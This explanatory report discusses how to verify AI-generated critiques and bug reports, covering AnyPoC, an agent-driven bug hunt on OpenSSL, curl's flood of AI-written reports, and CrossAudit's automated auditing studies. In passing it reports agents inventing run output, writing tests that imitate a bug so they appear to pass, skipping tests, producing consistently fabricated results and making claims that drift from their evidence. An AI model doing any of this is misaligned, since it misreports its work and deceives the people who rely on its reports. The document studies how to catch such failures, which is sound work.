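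When the model judges disagreed about a critique, people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science decided, which took about 90 hours in total. Replacing these people with a single model, even GPT-3.5, hardly changed the final rankings. Checking one specific claim therefore seems to take much less skill than answering the question. But the experiment covered only mathematics, and the human judges could consult language models, which may have brought their verdicts closer to the models'.

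### How much each witness leaves to trust

The table lists the kinds of witness by how much a checker must take on trust, starting with the least. The costs are rough estimates for an ordinary machine-learning paper.

| Witness | Who can check it | Cost of checking | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation with its location | Any reader | A minute | Whether the critic has understood the passage, and whether another passage answers the complaint |
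| Recomputed number | Anyone who knows the formula | Minutes | Whether the critic used the right inputs and the formula the authors meant |
| Counterexample | Someone who understands the claim | Minutes to hours | Whether the example meets the claim's conditions |
| Failing test | A programmer with the code | Minutes to hours, plus installation | Whether the test uses the program properly and expects the right result |
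| Rerun with one change | Someone with the code, data and computing power | Two or more full runs | Whether anything else changed, and whether chance explains the difference |

The witness that is easiest to check often proves the least. A reader can confirm in a minute that a sentence appears on page 6, but the critic may still have drawn the wrong conclusion from it. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study, the models attached quotations to their critiques, and some were still wrong. A rerun with one change, at the other end of the table, takes a lot of resources and requires the checker to trust more of the critic's set-up. But it is the only one of the five witnesses that normally measures how much a fault affected the result.

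### How AnyPoC turns a bug report into a test

In *ANYPoC*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system of agents that tries to turn written bug reports into critiques that can be run. For each report, the system looks for a proof of concept, meaning a script, series of commands or input file that triggers the bug.

1. An analyser reads the report and the code, works out what would reveal the bug, and rejects reports that are clearly wrong. One report complained that Wasmtime, a program for running WebAssembly code, copied zero bytes from an empty memory address. The analyser compared two versions of the Rust language's documentation and found that the rules had changed and the copy was allowed.
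2. A generator writes a test, runs it and revises it until it seems to trigger the bug. It then runs the finished test again and saves the output. It can also give up.
3. A checker, which can't see the generator's reasoning, states what signal should appear if the bug is real.
4. The checker copies the test into a clean workspace and runs it again.
5. The checker compares the new output with the expected signal and trusts its own run over the generator's. It also judges whether a real user or attacker could cause the same situation.

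In one case, the reported problem was that a program converted a 64-bit number to 32 bits. The checker's expected signal was an error from a tool that detects undefined behaviour. It ran the test in several settings, never saw the error and rejected the test. The checker names the expected signal before its own run but after reading the generator's saved output, so misleading output could still influence what it looks for.

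A test can reveal a fault by comparing two runs, even if nothing crashes. One bug in Firefox made certain conversions of text to numbers slow without changing any result. In the test, the same loop took 165 milliseconds with one input and 5 with another. Faults in experiments often have to be shown this way.

### What AnyPoC found and what it rejected

Zhao and colleagues paired AnyPoC with a simple bug-finding agent and ran them on 12 large programs, including Firefox, Chromium and OpenSSL. The agent produced about 2,700 reports, most of them false or duplicates. With AnyPoC's help, three of the researchers narrowed these down to 121 new bugs. Developers confirmed 108 of the bugs, fixed 92, and added 46 of the tests to their own test suites.

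The researchers also compared AnyPoC with ordinary coding agents on 96 true and 96 false reports, then judged every test by hand. Claude Code ran Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex ran GPT-5.2-Codex. Both models have since been superseded.

| | True reports: valid test | True reports: invalid test | True reports rejected | False reports rejected | Cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code alone | 43 | 51 | 2 | 4 | $2.42 |
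| AnyPoC with Claude Code | 62 | 6 | 28 | 82 | $5.02 |
| Codex alone | 47 | 40 | 9 | 14 | $1.26 |
| AnyPoC with Codex | 61 | 2 | 33 | 92 | $2.61 |

Without AnyPoC, the agents produced a supposed proof for nearly every false report. So asking a model to attach a test isn't enough, because someone still has to check the test. AnyPoC cost about twice as much per report, but spending the same money on a second run of Claude Code still gave worse results. The two Claude Code runs produced 366 tests for people to inspect, including valid tests for 56 true reports, while AnyPoC produced 82 tests, including valid tests for 62 true reports.

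These results probably overstate AnyPoC's performance, because half of the false reports were ones it had already rejected during the bug hunt. Its clearest advantage is in rejecting false reports. On reports that other people had submitted, AnyPoC with Codex rejected 47 of 48 false ones, compared with eight for Codex alone. It produced valid tests for 26 of 48 true ones, hardly more than the 24 that Codex produced alone.

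Half of the reports in the comparison were true, a far larger share than in the bug hunt. If one report in ten were true and the other rates stayed the same, about 32% of the tests from AnyPoC with Claude Code would be valid, and about 62% of those from AnyPoC with Codex. For Claude Code alone, the figure would be under 5%.

AnyPoC rejected most false reports before running any tests. On average, its two versions rejected 87 false reports. The analyser rejected 62.5 of these by reading the code and documentation, the generator rejected 18, and the checker rejected 6.5. A good part of AnyPoC's success therefore comes from a model's judgment rather than from running tests. Running tests may still add a good deal, since the analyser dealt with the easier cases.

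### How a test can mislead

A test can produce the expected output without proving anything about the software. Zhao and colleagues classed a test as invalid in three situations:

- It was a separate program that imitated the software and never ran the suspect code.
- It called internal functions, supplied invalid data or needed an unrealistic set-up, although ordinary use of the software could have triggered the bug.
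- It failed for a reason that had nothing to do with the bug.

Agents also sometimes invented the output of a run. Repeating the run exposes this, but a test that imitates the bug will produce the same result every time, so someone has to read the test and confirm that it runs the original code.

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) reports another misleading test, from a 31-day bug hunt by one person. The test appeared to show that wolfSSL, an encryption library, leaked secret information, but it had detected a value that it had calculated itself. Agarwal then added a rule that a test must measure its target's behaviour, not its own by-products.

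### Ten reviewers and one experiment

In the same bug hunt, Agarwal used more than 80 agents to look for flaws in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Agents wrongly agreed that it contained a Bleichenbacher padding oracle, a type of flaw in which software reacts differently depending on whether a tampered message decrypts to a correctly formatted one. An attacker who sends many altered messages can use these differences to decrypt a secret. Agarwal writes that more than 80 agents endorsed the flaw, though the detailed account mentions ten dedicated reviewers, all of whom confirmed it.

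A fresh agent then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases that mattered returned identical values, so an attacker would learn nothing from them. The reviewers had assumed that correct formatting meant the software had recovered the real key. That is true of the original message, but an altered message with correct formatting yields a wrong key, which fails a later check. An attacker cannot tell this failure from one caused by bad formatting.

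All the reviewers had reasoned from the same false assumption, so more reviewers of the same kind would probably have agreed with them. The experiment didn't depend on that assumption. Agarwal afterwards made testing a required stage, although some untested candidates with strong arguments could still advance with a warning.

Reviewers also made the opposite mistake. Agents reviewing lcms2, a library that manages colours in images, found a calculation that could overflow, producing a result too large for the space reserved for it. They unanimously rejected the finding because an attacker would need a 174-megabyte file to trigger it. Agarwal assigned another agent to look for a smaller trigger, and it found one of 4.8 kilobytes. The flaw is now a published vulnerability. The first reviewers had treated the lack of a practical demonstration as evidence that none existed.

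Agarwal's account supports testing as a final check, but it doesn't measure how much testing helps. The procedure changed during the hunt, one person made the important decisions, and nobody counted the real flaws that the agents rejected.

### How unverified reports exhausted curl's maintainers

Checking other people's claims is a burden for the maintainers of curl, a free program and library for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it, has described this burden in a series of blog posts that includes *The pressure* (2026).

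From 2019, curl paid rewards for reports of security flaws, which led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in payments. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports had proved correct, but in 2025 the share fell below 5% as people submitted plausible reports written by AI. Some took a long time to disprove, and Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote of a serious mental toll. The project ended the rewards on 31 January 2026. Money probably attracted some of the false reports but can't be the whole explanation, because other open-source projects that paid rewards saw no similar rise.

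The quality of reports then improved, perhaps because of better models, the end of the rewards or both. According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, which summarizes another of Stenberg's posts, the confirmed share returned to about 15% or 16%. But by May the project was receiving more than one report a day, double the rate of 2025, and Stenberg was spending almost all his time on them. If 100 reports with 5% confirmed become 200 with 15% confirmed, the number of unconfirmed reports rises from 95 to 170, and the maintainers also have to fix the flaws described in the other 30.

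Stenberg asks people who report vulnerabilities to include a reproducer, a script that triggers the problem. He explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* and related posts that the project needs one anyway to understand the problem and test the fix. If the reporter doesn't provide one, the maintainers have to write it.

Even when every report includes a reproducer, people still have much to judge. In November 2026, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with a reproducer. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers initially judged five to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs, three not to be bugs, and one to be completely wrong. The fix proposed in that last report would have replaced correct code with code that introduced the flaw the report described.

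Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, but only five correctly described it as a vulnerability. A reproducer can show that a program misbehaves, but people still have to decide whether the misbehaviour matters. Stenberg also notes that many of the problems had never affected a user. Reviewers of experiments face the same question when a critique identifies a real fault that may not have changed the result.

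### A worked example: test data in the normalization

Suppose the image-classifier team trains on 8,000 pictures and tests on 2,000, and its five runs really do average 84%. Before training, a script normalizes the pictures by subtracting the average brightness from every pixel and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much brightness varies. The team should calculate both numbers from the training pictures alone, because the test pictures should play no part in building the classifier.

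A model reviewer reads the script and writes this critique.

> The script calculates the mean and standard deviation from all 10,000 pictures, including the 2,000 test pictures. This raises the reported accuracy by at least one percentage point.

The critique contains two claims, and the first is easy to check. Suppose average brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.45 for the training pictures and 0.55 for the test pictures. The average over all 10,000 is 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.47. If the team's script used 0.47, it included the test pictures. If it used 0.45, the critique is wrong and there is no need to train anything. That could happen if an earlier script had already removed the test pictures from the list but left it named `all_pictures`.

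If the first claim holds, checking the second requires a rerun with one change. The critic attaches this Python script, which uses the team's own training and scoring functions.

```python
import numpy as np

def run(reference, seed):
    # Use the reference pictures to set the scale.
    mean, std = reference.mean(), reference.std()
    model = train_classifier((train_x - mean) / std, train_y, seed)
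    return accuracy_percent(model, (test_x - mean) / std, test_y)

all_x = np.concatenate([train_x, test_x])

for seed in [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]:
    original = run(all_x, seed)      # as the team did it
    corrected = run(train_x, seed)   # training pictures only
    print(seed, original, corrected, original - corrected)
```

For each of the team's five random starting values, the script trains one classifier with the original normalization and one with the correction, keeping everything else the same. Before running it, the critic states how to interpret the result.

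- The original runs must average within half a point of the published 84%. Otherwise the script isn't reproducing the team's experiment, and its result doesn't count.
- The second claim is confirmed if the whole 95% confidence interval for the average drop in accuracy lies above one point.
- It is refuted if the whole interval lies below one point.
- It is unresolved if the interval includes one point.

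Here are three possible outcomes.

| Drop in accuracy in each pair of runs (points) | Average | 95% confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8, 2.4, 2.1, 1.6, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 to 2.4 | Confirmed |
| 0.3, −0.1, 0.2, 0.0, 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 | Refuted |
| 2.5, −0.5, 1.8, 0.2, 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 to 2.5 | Unresolved |

The second outcome is quite likely because the script rescales training and test pictures in the same way. In that case, the team should still correct the code, but the critic was wrong about the effect on the result. In the third case, more runs might settle the question.

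Even the first outcome doesn't refute the paper's main claim, which is that removing blurry pictures raises accuracy from 81% to 84%. The team probably normalized the pictures the same way for both classifiers. If the correction lowers their accuracies to 79% and 82%, the three-point gain remains. To challenge the gain, the critic would have to rerun both classifiers, which takes 20 training runs instead of ten.

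### Concerns that nobody can run

Many serious faults cannot be shown by running a script, such as asking the wrong question, choosing an unrepresentative test set or drawing too broad a conclusion. A critic can quote the conclusion next to the evidence, but a person has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough. Tu and colleagues note that model reviewers raise reasonable objections even to very good papers, and that it is often hard to tell whether those objections are valid.

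A critic who reports an omission, such as a paper's failure to say how many classifiers the team trained, has no passage to quote, and a checker may have to search the whole paper to confirm the claim. But if the critic is wrong, the authors can refute the claim with a single quotation. Journals could therefore accept such critiques as claims that a result can't be verified as written, and ask the authors to point to the passage or supply the information.

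Some faults could be demonstrated with runnable code, but that code is hard to build. In *From Discussion to Execution*, Ayon, Wardat and Ahmed (2026) tried to turn online discussions of faulty data-science code into working examples. The discussions often lacked the data or the names of required software, so a language model had to invent data and guess which software was needed. With Qwen 2.5, an old model, 60% of the faulty programs and 52% of the corrected ones ran. A newer model would probably do better, but invented data can't show whether a fault changed a published result.

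Other tests require too much computing. Rerunning an experiment with one change takes at least as much computing as the original, and a university reviewer can't retrain a large commercial model to test one objection. A critic can sometimes run a smaller version of the experiment, but the authors may fairly reply that the effect would disappear at full size.

A strict rule that every critique must be runnable would therefore suppress some true ones. AnyPoC rejected 28 of the 96 true reports in one version and 33 in the other. It also issues the same rejection for reports it classifies as false and reports it can't build a test for, so a developer who sees only the rejection can't tell which reports deserve another look. In peer review, such a rule might also encourage critics to focus on small, easily demonstrated faults and ignore a doubtful design.

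One reply is to label unproven critiques instead of discarding them. Marro and colleagues' "unresolved" verdict would allow this, and curl already does it for less serious vulnerabilities, which people have reported in public since 26 October 2026. As Stenberg describes, each report is labelled as awaiting assessment until the maintainers decide whether the problem is a vulnerability and how severe it is. Anyone can comment, and the maintainers will reconsider a decision if someone argues convincingly against it. A journal could similarly mark each critique as confirmed, refuted, tested without a clear result or untested, and record why any untested critique had not been tested.

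Labels don't reduce the number of critiques, so an editor might read the confirmed ones first and never reach the rest. Limiting how many untested critiques a model may submit would help, and would encourage it to choose the most serious ones. Marro and colleagues treat an excessive number of claims as grounds for rejecting a critique, although no model in their experiment submitted that many. Agarwal suggests asking a new agent that has not seen the earlier arguments to prove unanimously rejected findings right. This step is untested, but a similar assignment saved the lcms2 flaw from being dismissed.

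Agarwal's work on the official definition of C++ shows that evidence can help even when there is no program to test. The agents wrote 587 small programs, ran them through several compilers and looked for differences in their results, which can indicate unclear wording in the definition or a mistake in a compiler. People then had to decide what the wording meant. In one case, several agents had confirmed a supposed defect that was really a deliberate decision, recorded only in the change history of an earlier proposal.

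## Dividing the work between automatic checks and model readings

An ordinary program can establish some facts without judgment, such as whether a number in a report matches the log it came from. If the check fails, anyone can run it again to confirm the failure. Finding other faults requires reading and judgment. CrossAudit, a system for checking work that a model has produced, uses programs for the first kind of check and a language model for the second. Zhaohe Dong, an independent researcher, tested this division in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, a preprint from November 2026.

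### How CrossAudit reaches a verdict

1. A model, the generator, writes a set of files, such as an analysis script, its results and a report.
2. Programs check the files. The checks for scientific work require every quantity to have a unit and every input file to exist. Each number in the report must also name the file and passage it came from, and a program compares the two.
3. A second model, the auditor, reads the same files along with the results of the checks. It marks each problem it finds as blocking or advisory. CrossAudit refuses to run if its settings name the same developer for both models.
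4. A program works out the verdict. A failed check blocks the work, whatever the auditor thinks of it. If only the auditor objects, the project's settings determine whether the objection blocks the work or goes to a person.
5. The generator gets up to three attempts to repair blocked work. CrossAudit rejects edits to anything outside the audit and alerts the auditor if the generator has skipped a test.

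Dong preregistered every study that called a model. But Claude designed, ran and wrote up the studies under Dong's direction, GPT-6 Astra, one of the auditors under test, reviewed every report, and no person rated anything. The main counts depend on test programs and deliberately added faults, so they are more trustworthy than the explanations of why auditors missed things.

### Readings of general and scientific code

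For the first study, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote two solutions to each of 540 short Python problems. It could see only some of the tests for each problem, and 110 solutions passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. GPT-5.6 Terra read each of these 110 solutions, and each of a sample of 150 correct ones, eight times. A solution counted as flagged if Terra reported a blocking problem in any of the eight readings.

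A single reading flagged 10.7% of the defective solutions. Eight readings together flagged 30.0% of the defective solutions and 16.0% of the correct ones. The eighth reading still added about two percentage points of recall, so recall had not levelled off. These figures cover only defects that the visible tests had missed, which are probably harder to spot than most.

An auditor can flag a defective solution without identifying its fault. In the one reading whose comments Dong examined, the auditor flagged nine of the 110 defective solutions but described the actual failure in only five to seven of them.

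The second study used SciCode, a collection of research problems divided into steps, with numerical tests written by scientists. The auditor saw none of the tests. At first, its instructions described the whole problem as the task, although each program covered only one step. With eight readings, the auditor flagged 87.7% of the defective programs and 68.7% of the correct ones, partly because it objected that a single step did not solve the whole problem. Dong then reworded the task to ask for only that step. On the same programs, the share flagged fell to 72.8% of the defective ones and 36.0% of the correct ones.

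### Recall without a false-positive rate

The table adds the precision each auditor would have if one program in ten were defective.

| Code and auditor | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | Precision if 10% are defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| General: Claude Sonnet 4.6, 8 readings | 3.6% | 3.3% | 11% |
| General: GPT-5.6 Terra, 8 readings | 30.0% | 16.0% | 17% |
| General: GPT-6 Astra, 4 readings | 32.7% | 10.7% | 25% |
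| General: three models, 20 readings in total | 48.2% | 36.0% | 13% |
| General: GPT-5.6 Terra, 8 readings, one added instruction | 60.9% | 36.7% | 16% |
| Scientific: GPT-5.6 Terra, 8 readings, whole problem as task | 87.7% | 68.7% | 12% |
| Scientific: GPT-5.6 Terra, 8 readings, one step as task | 72.8% | 36.0% | 18% |

Flagging programs at random would give a precision of 10%, and the auditor with the highest recall, 87.7%, barely exceeds that. Recall in the table ranges from 4% to 88%, but precision only from 11% to 25%, so recall differs mostly because some auditors flag programs more readily than others.

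The fifth row adds an instruction for the auditor to look for what the visible tests did not cover. The instruction doubled recall and more than doubled false alarms. In a smaller test, it did not clearly improve the generator's code after one revision.

Some of the flags on programs counted as correct may have been justified, since a program can pass a set of tests and still be wrong. Dong ran 20 of these flagged programs on inputs named in the auditor's comments, and two gave different answers from the reference solution.

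Other studies show the same problem with recall. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six models reviewed statistical claims, and all six criticized every valid claim. Criticism of a flawed claim was therefore informative only if it named the actual flaw. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) tested whether models notice when a study's evidence doesn't support its assumptions. The small model Llama 3.1 8B caught 95% of the cases where the flawed evidence was on the page, compared with 89% for GPT-4o. But models differed substantially in how often they flagged sound versions, so high recall did not show that a model could tell flawed versions from sound ones.

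Dong cites a test from *The replication trap* (Chelate and Heuer, 2026) in which model reviewers flagged 17% to 50% of correct statistical scripts. If one script in ten were faulty, only 18% to 40% of the reviewers' flags would be right, even if they caught every faulty script. The result needs confirmation because the paper was published on clawRxiv, which a guide for its users describes as a platform where AI agents publish papers on their own.

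"False-positive rate" can also mean different things. Zubeldia and colleagues use it for the share of a reviewer's flags that are false, not the share of sound items that it flags. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 raised fewer false flags on machine-learning papers, nine instead of 12, but its rate by this measure rose from 9% to 13% because its total flags fell by a larger proportion, from 131 to 69.

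### Does the auditor need to come from another developer?

CrossAudit's designers assume that a model is biased when it judges work by models from its own developer. Dong's first study seems to support them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged only four of the 110 defective programs written by Claude Haiku, while GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 33. However, the two auditors differed in more than their developer, so other differences may explain the gap.

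Claude Sonnet labeled problems as blocking less often than Terra did, and it also flagged fewer correct programs. But when Dong also counted advisory comments, Sonnet commented on more of the defective programs than Terra did (59.1% versus 34.5%).

The auditors also ran with different sampling settings. CrossAudit set Sonnet's temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, to 0, so its eight readings were nearly identical and worth little more than one effective vote. Terra didn't accept a temperature setting, and its answers varied. Going from one reading to eight raised Terra's recall by 19.3 points and Sonnet's by 3.0, which widened the gap between them from 10.1 points to 26.4.

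To isolate the effect of independence, researchers would have to compare auditors at the same sampling settings and false-positive rate. They would also need to test the auditors on programs written by GPT models, to see whether Terra loses its advantage.

### Reports that agree with themselves

Dong's third study tested how well the two tiers check reported results. It used 74 correct SciCode programs, each with its inputs, a run log, a results file and a short report. The study compared a clean version of each set with a faulty one. In 49 of the faulty sets, the files contradicted one another, for example because two digits were swapped in the report. The other 25 were consistent fabrications, in which the log, the results file and the report all gave the same wrong number.

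Tracing each number to its source caught all 49 inconsistent reports and raised no false alarms. It caught none of the 25 fabrications, because every number matched its source. The auditor flagged 23 of them, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case, it calculated 1 where the report gave 1,000. Two of the 23 objections rested on wrong calculations.

The auditor also flagged 12 of the 74 clean sets. In eight of them, it had found a real mistake in how the study had built the set, such as a report claiming that the program read its inputs from a file when they were written in the code. If nobody had read the flags, all 12 would have counted as false alarms.

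A third method, rerunning the program and comparing its output with the report, caught 70 of the 74 faults. In the four it missed, the correct answer was so close to zero that the change fell within the permitted rounding error. An automatic check can therefore expose a consistent fabrication if it repeats the calculation instead of comparing records. Many experiments, unlike these programs, are slow to run.

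### Data that looks plausible

For the fourth study, Dong took 280 samples of 120 rows each from four scientific tables, on subjects such as the strength of concrete. Half of the samples contained an added fault. The two tiers were a program that applied rules from the table's documentation, such as permitted ranges, and GPT-5.6 Terra, which read each sample four times.

| Fault | Samples | Flagged by the program | Flagged only by the model | Flagged by neither |
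|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible negative values, duplicated rows, placeholder numbers or rounded values | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed units or swapped columns | 40 | 12 | 20 | 8 |
| Outcomes shuffled between rows | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| All | 140 | 92 | 20 | 28 |

Together, the two tiers flagged 112 of the 140 faulty samples. The program flagged no clean samples and the model flagged four. The model's best catches relied on what the numbers meant. For instance, it flagged an average radius of 1.6 picometres as impossible for three atoms whose radii differed by up to 135 picometres. The average was in the wrong unit.

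The choice of model also matters here. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 67 of the 140 clean samples, mostly because it miscounted rows or columns or claimed that data was missing.

A program can catch more flaws when people tell it what to expect. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) planted flaws, such as a risk factor with its effect reversed, in 24 models that predict patients' outcomes. The researchers' script had a list of established risk factors and found all 24 flaws, including the eight reversals, although they had expected a language model to beat it at finding reversals. The language model found 23 of the flaws in all three of its attempts at each, but missed the smallest reversal every time.

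### Keeping the records that checks need

A program can trace a number only if there is a record of where it came from. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes XCIENTIST (or XScientist), an AI scientist that keeps such records as it works. Its evidence graph links methods, datasets and test conditions from almost 50,000 computer science papers to the passages that describe them. Before each stage of an experiment, a validation contract sets out the permitted inputs, the required outputs and the checks that the work must pass. One contract requires testing a new method with each of its components switched off in turn. Separate validators inspect the files before the next stage can begin.

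XCIENTIST is designed to prevent claim drift, a mismatch between what a study claims and its sources, code or experiments. One project was meant to add corrections to an existing traffic-forecasting model, but the first version of the code replaced the model instead. Reporting that the code added corrections to the existing model would have been claim drift.

In an audit by XCIENTIST's builders, a language model compared claims by four AI scientists with the systems' own records. XCIENTIST's drift rates ranged from 3.6% to 16.7%, depending on the task and the kind of evidence, and were lower than the other systems' in every comparison. These rates also include claims that the auditor could not verify, and the results look different when those claims are counted separately.

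| System | Claims checked against evidence | Confirmed mismatches | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 (1%) | 26 (7%) |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 (1%) | 56 (50%) |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 (5%) | 65 (59%) |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 (6%) | 51 (42%) |

XCIENTIST's advantage was mainly that its claims were easier to check. When GPT-6 Astra searched more widely for evidence on the other systems' 172 unverifiable claims, it found support for 113 and mismatches in 34. Human reviewers checked 20 of the audit's labels, keeping 14 and changing six. They changed five of those six from "unverifiable" after finding the missing records. Wang and colleagues did not test how much the evidence graph or the contracts contributed to the result.

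### What is left for a person

Some consistent errors will pass both tiers. Dong's auditor could check the fabricated results by working through the code because the calculations were small. It could not work out an image classifier's accuracy that way, so a false 84% that appeared in both the logs and the paper would probably survive unless someone repeated the training. One of Dong's studies audited the wrong programs for 384 readings. The automatic checks correctly confirmed that the programs were the same in every condition. Claude discovered the mistake only when it noticed that a program's output matched the answer the program had supposedly got wrong.

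Both tiers also missed the shuffled outcomes because each row looked plausible on its own. A statistical test might show that the usual relationship between the columns had weakened, but someone has to think of that test and decide how strong the relationship should be.

Other faults depend on what the author intended. Three models left 57 of the 110 defective Python solutions unflagged after 20 readings. Two models later judged that the problem descriptions for 44 of these did not specify what the program should do in the case where it failed. Claude was one of the two judges and knew the hypothesis, so the figure is tentative. But when instructions are ambiguous, more readings can't determine the right answer, and a person has to choose one.

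Omissions often need a person as well. In *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations*, the system caught at least 86% of flaws when the faulty evidence was present, but only 45% when the evidence was missing. It returned "unknown" in the cases it missed instead of approving the study. A human reviewer could turn those answers into questions for the authors.

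A person also has to rule on objections that only the model raises, since some will be wrong, just as some of its calculations were. Neither Dong's studies nor the XCIENTIST audit tested whether the tiers can detect a badly designed experiment, so someone who knows the field would still have to judge, for example, whether the image-classifier team had tuned both classifiers fairly.
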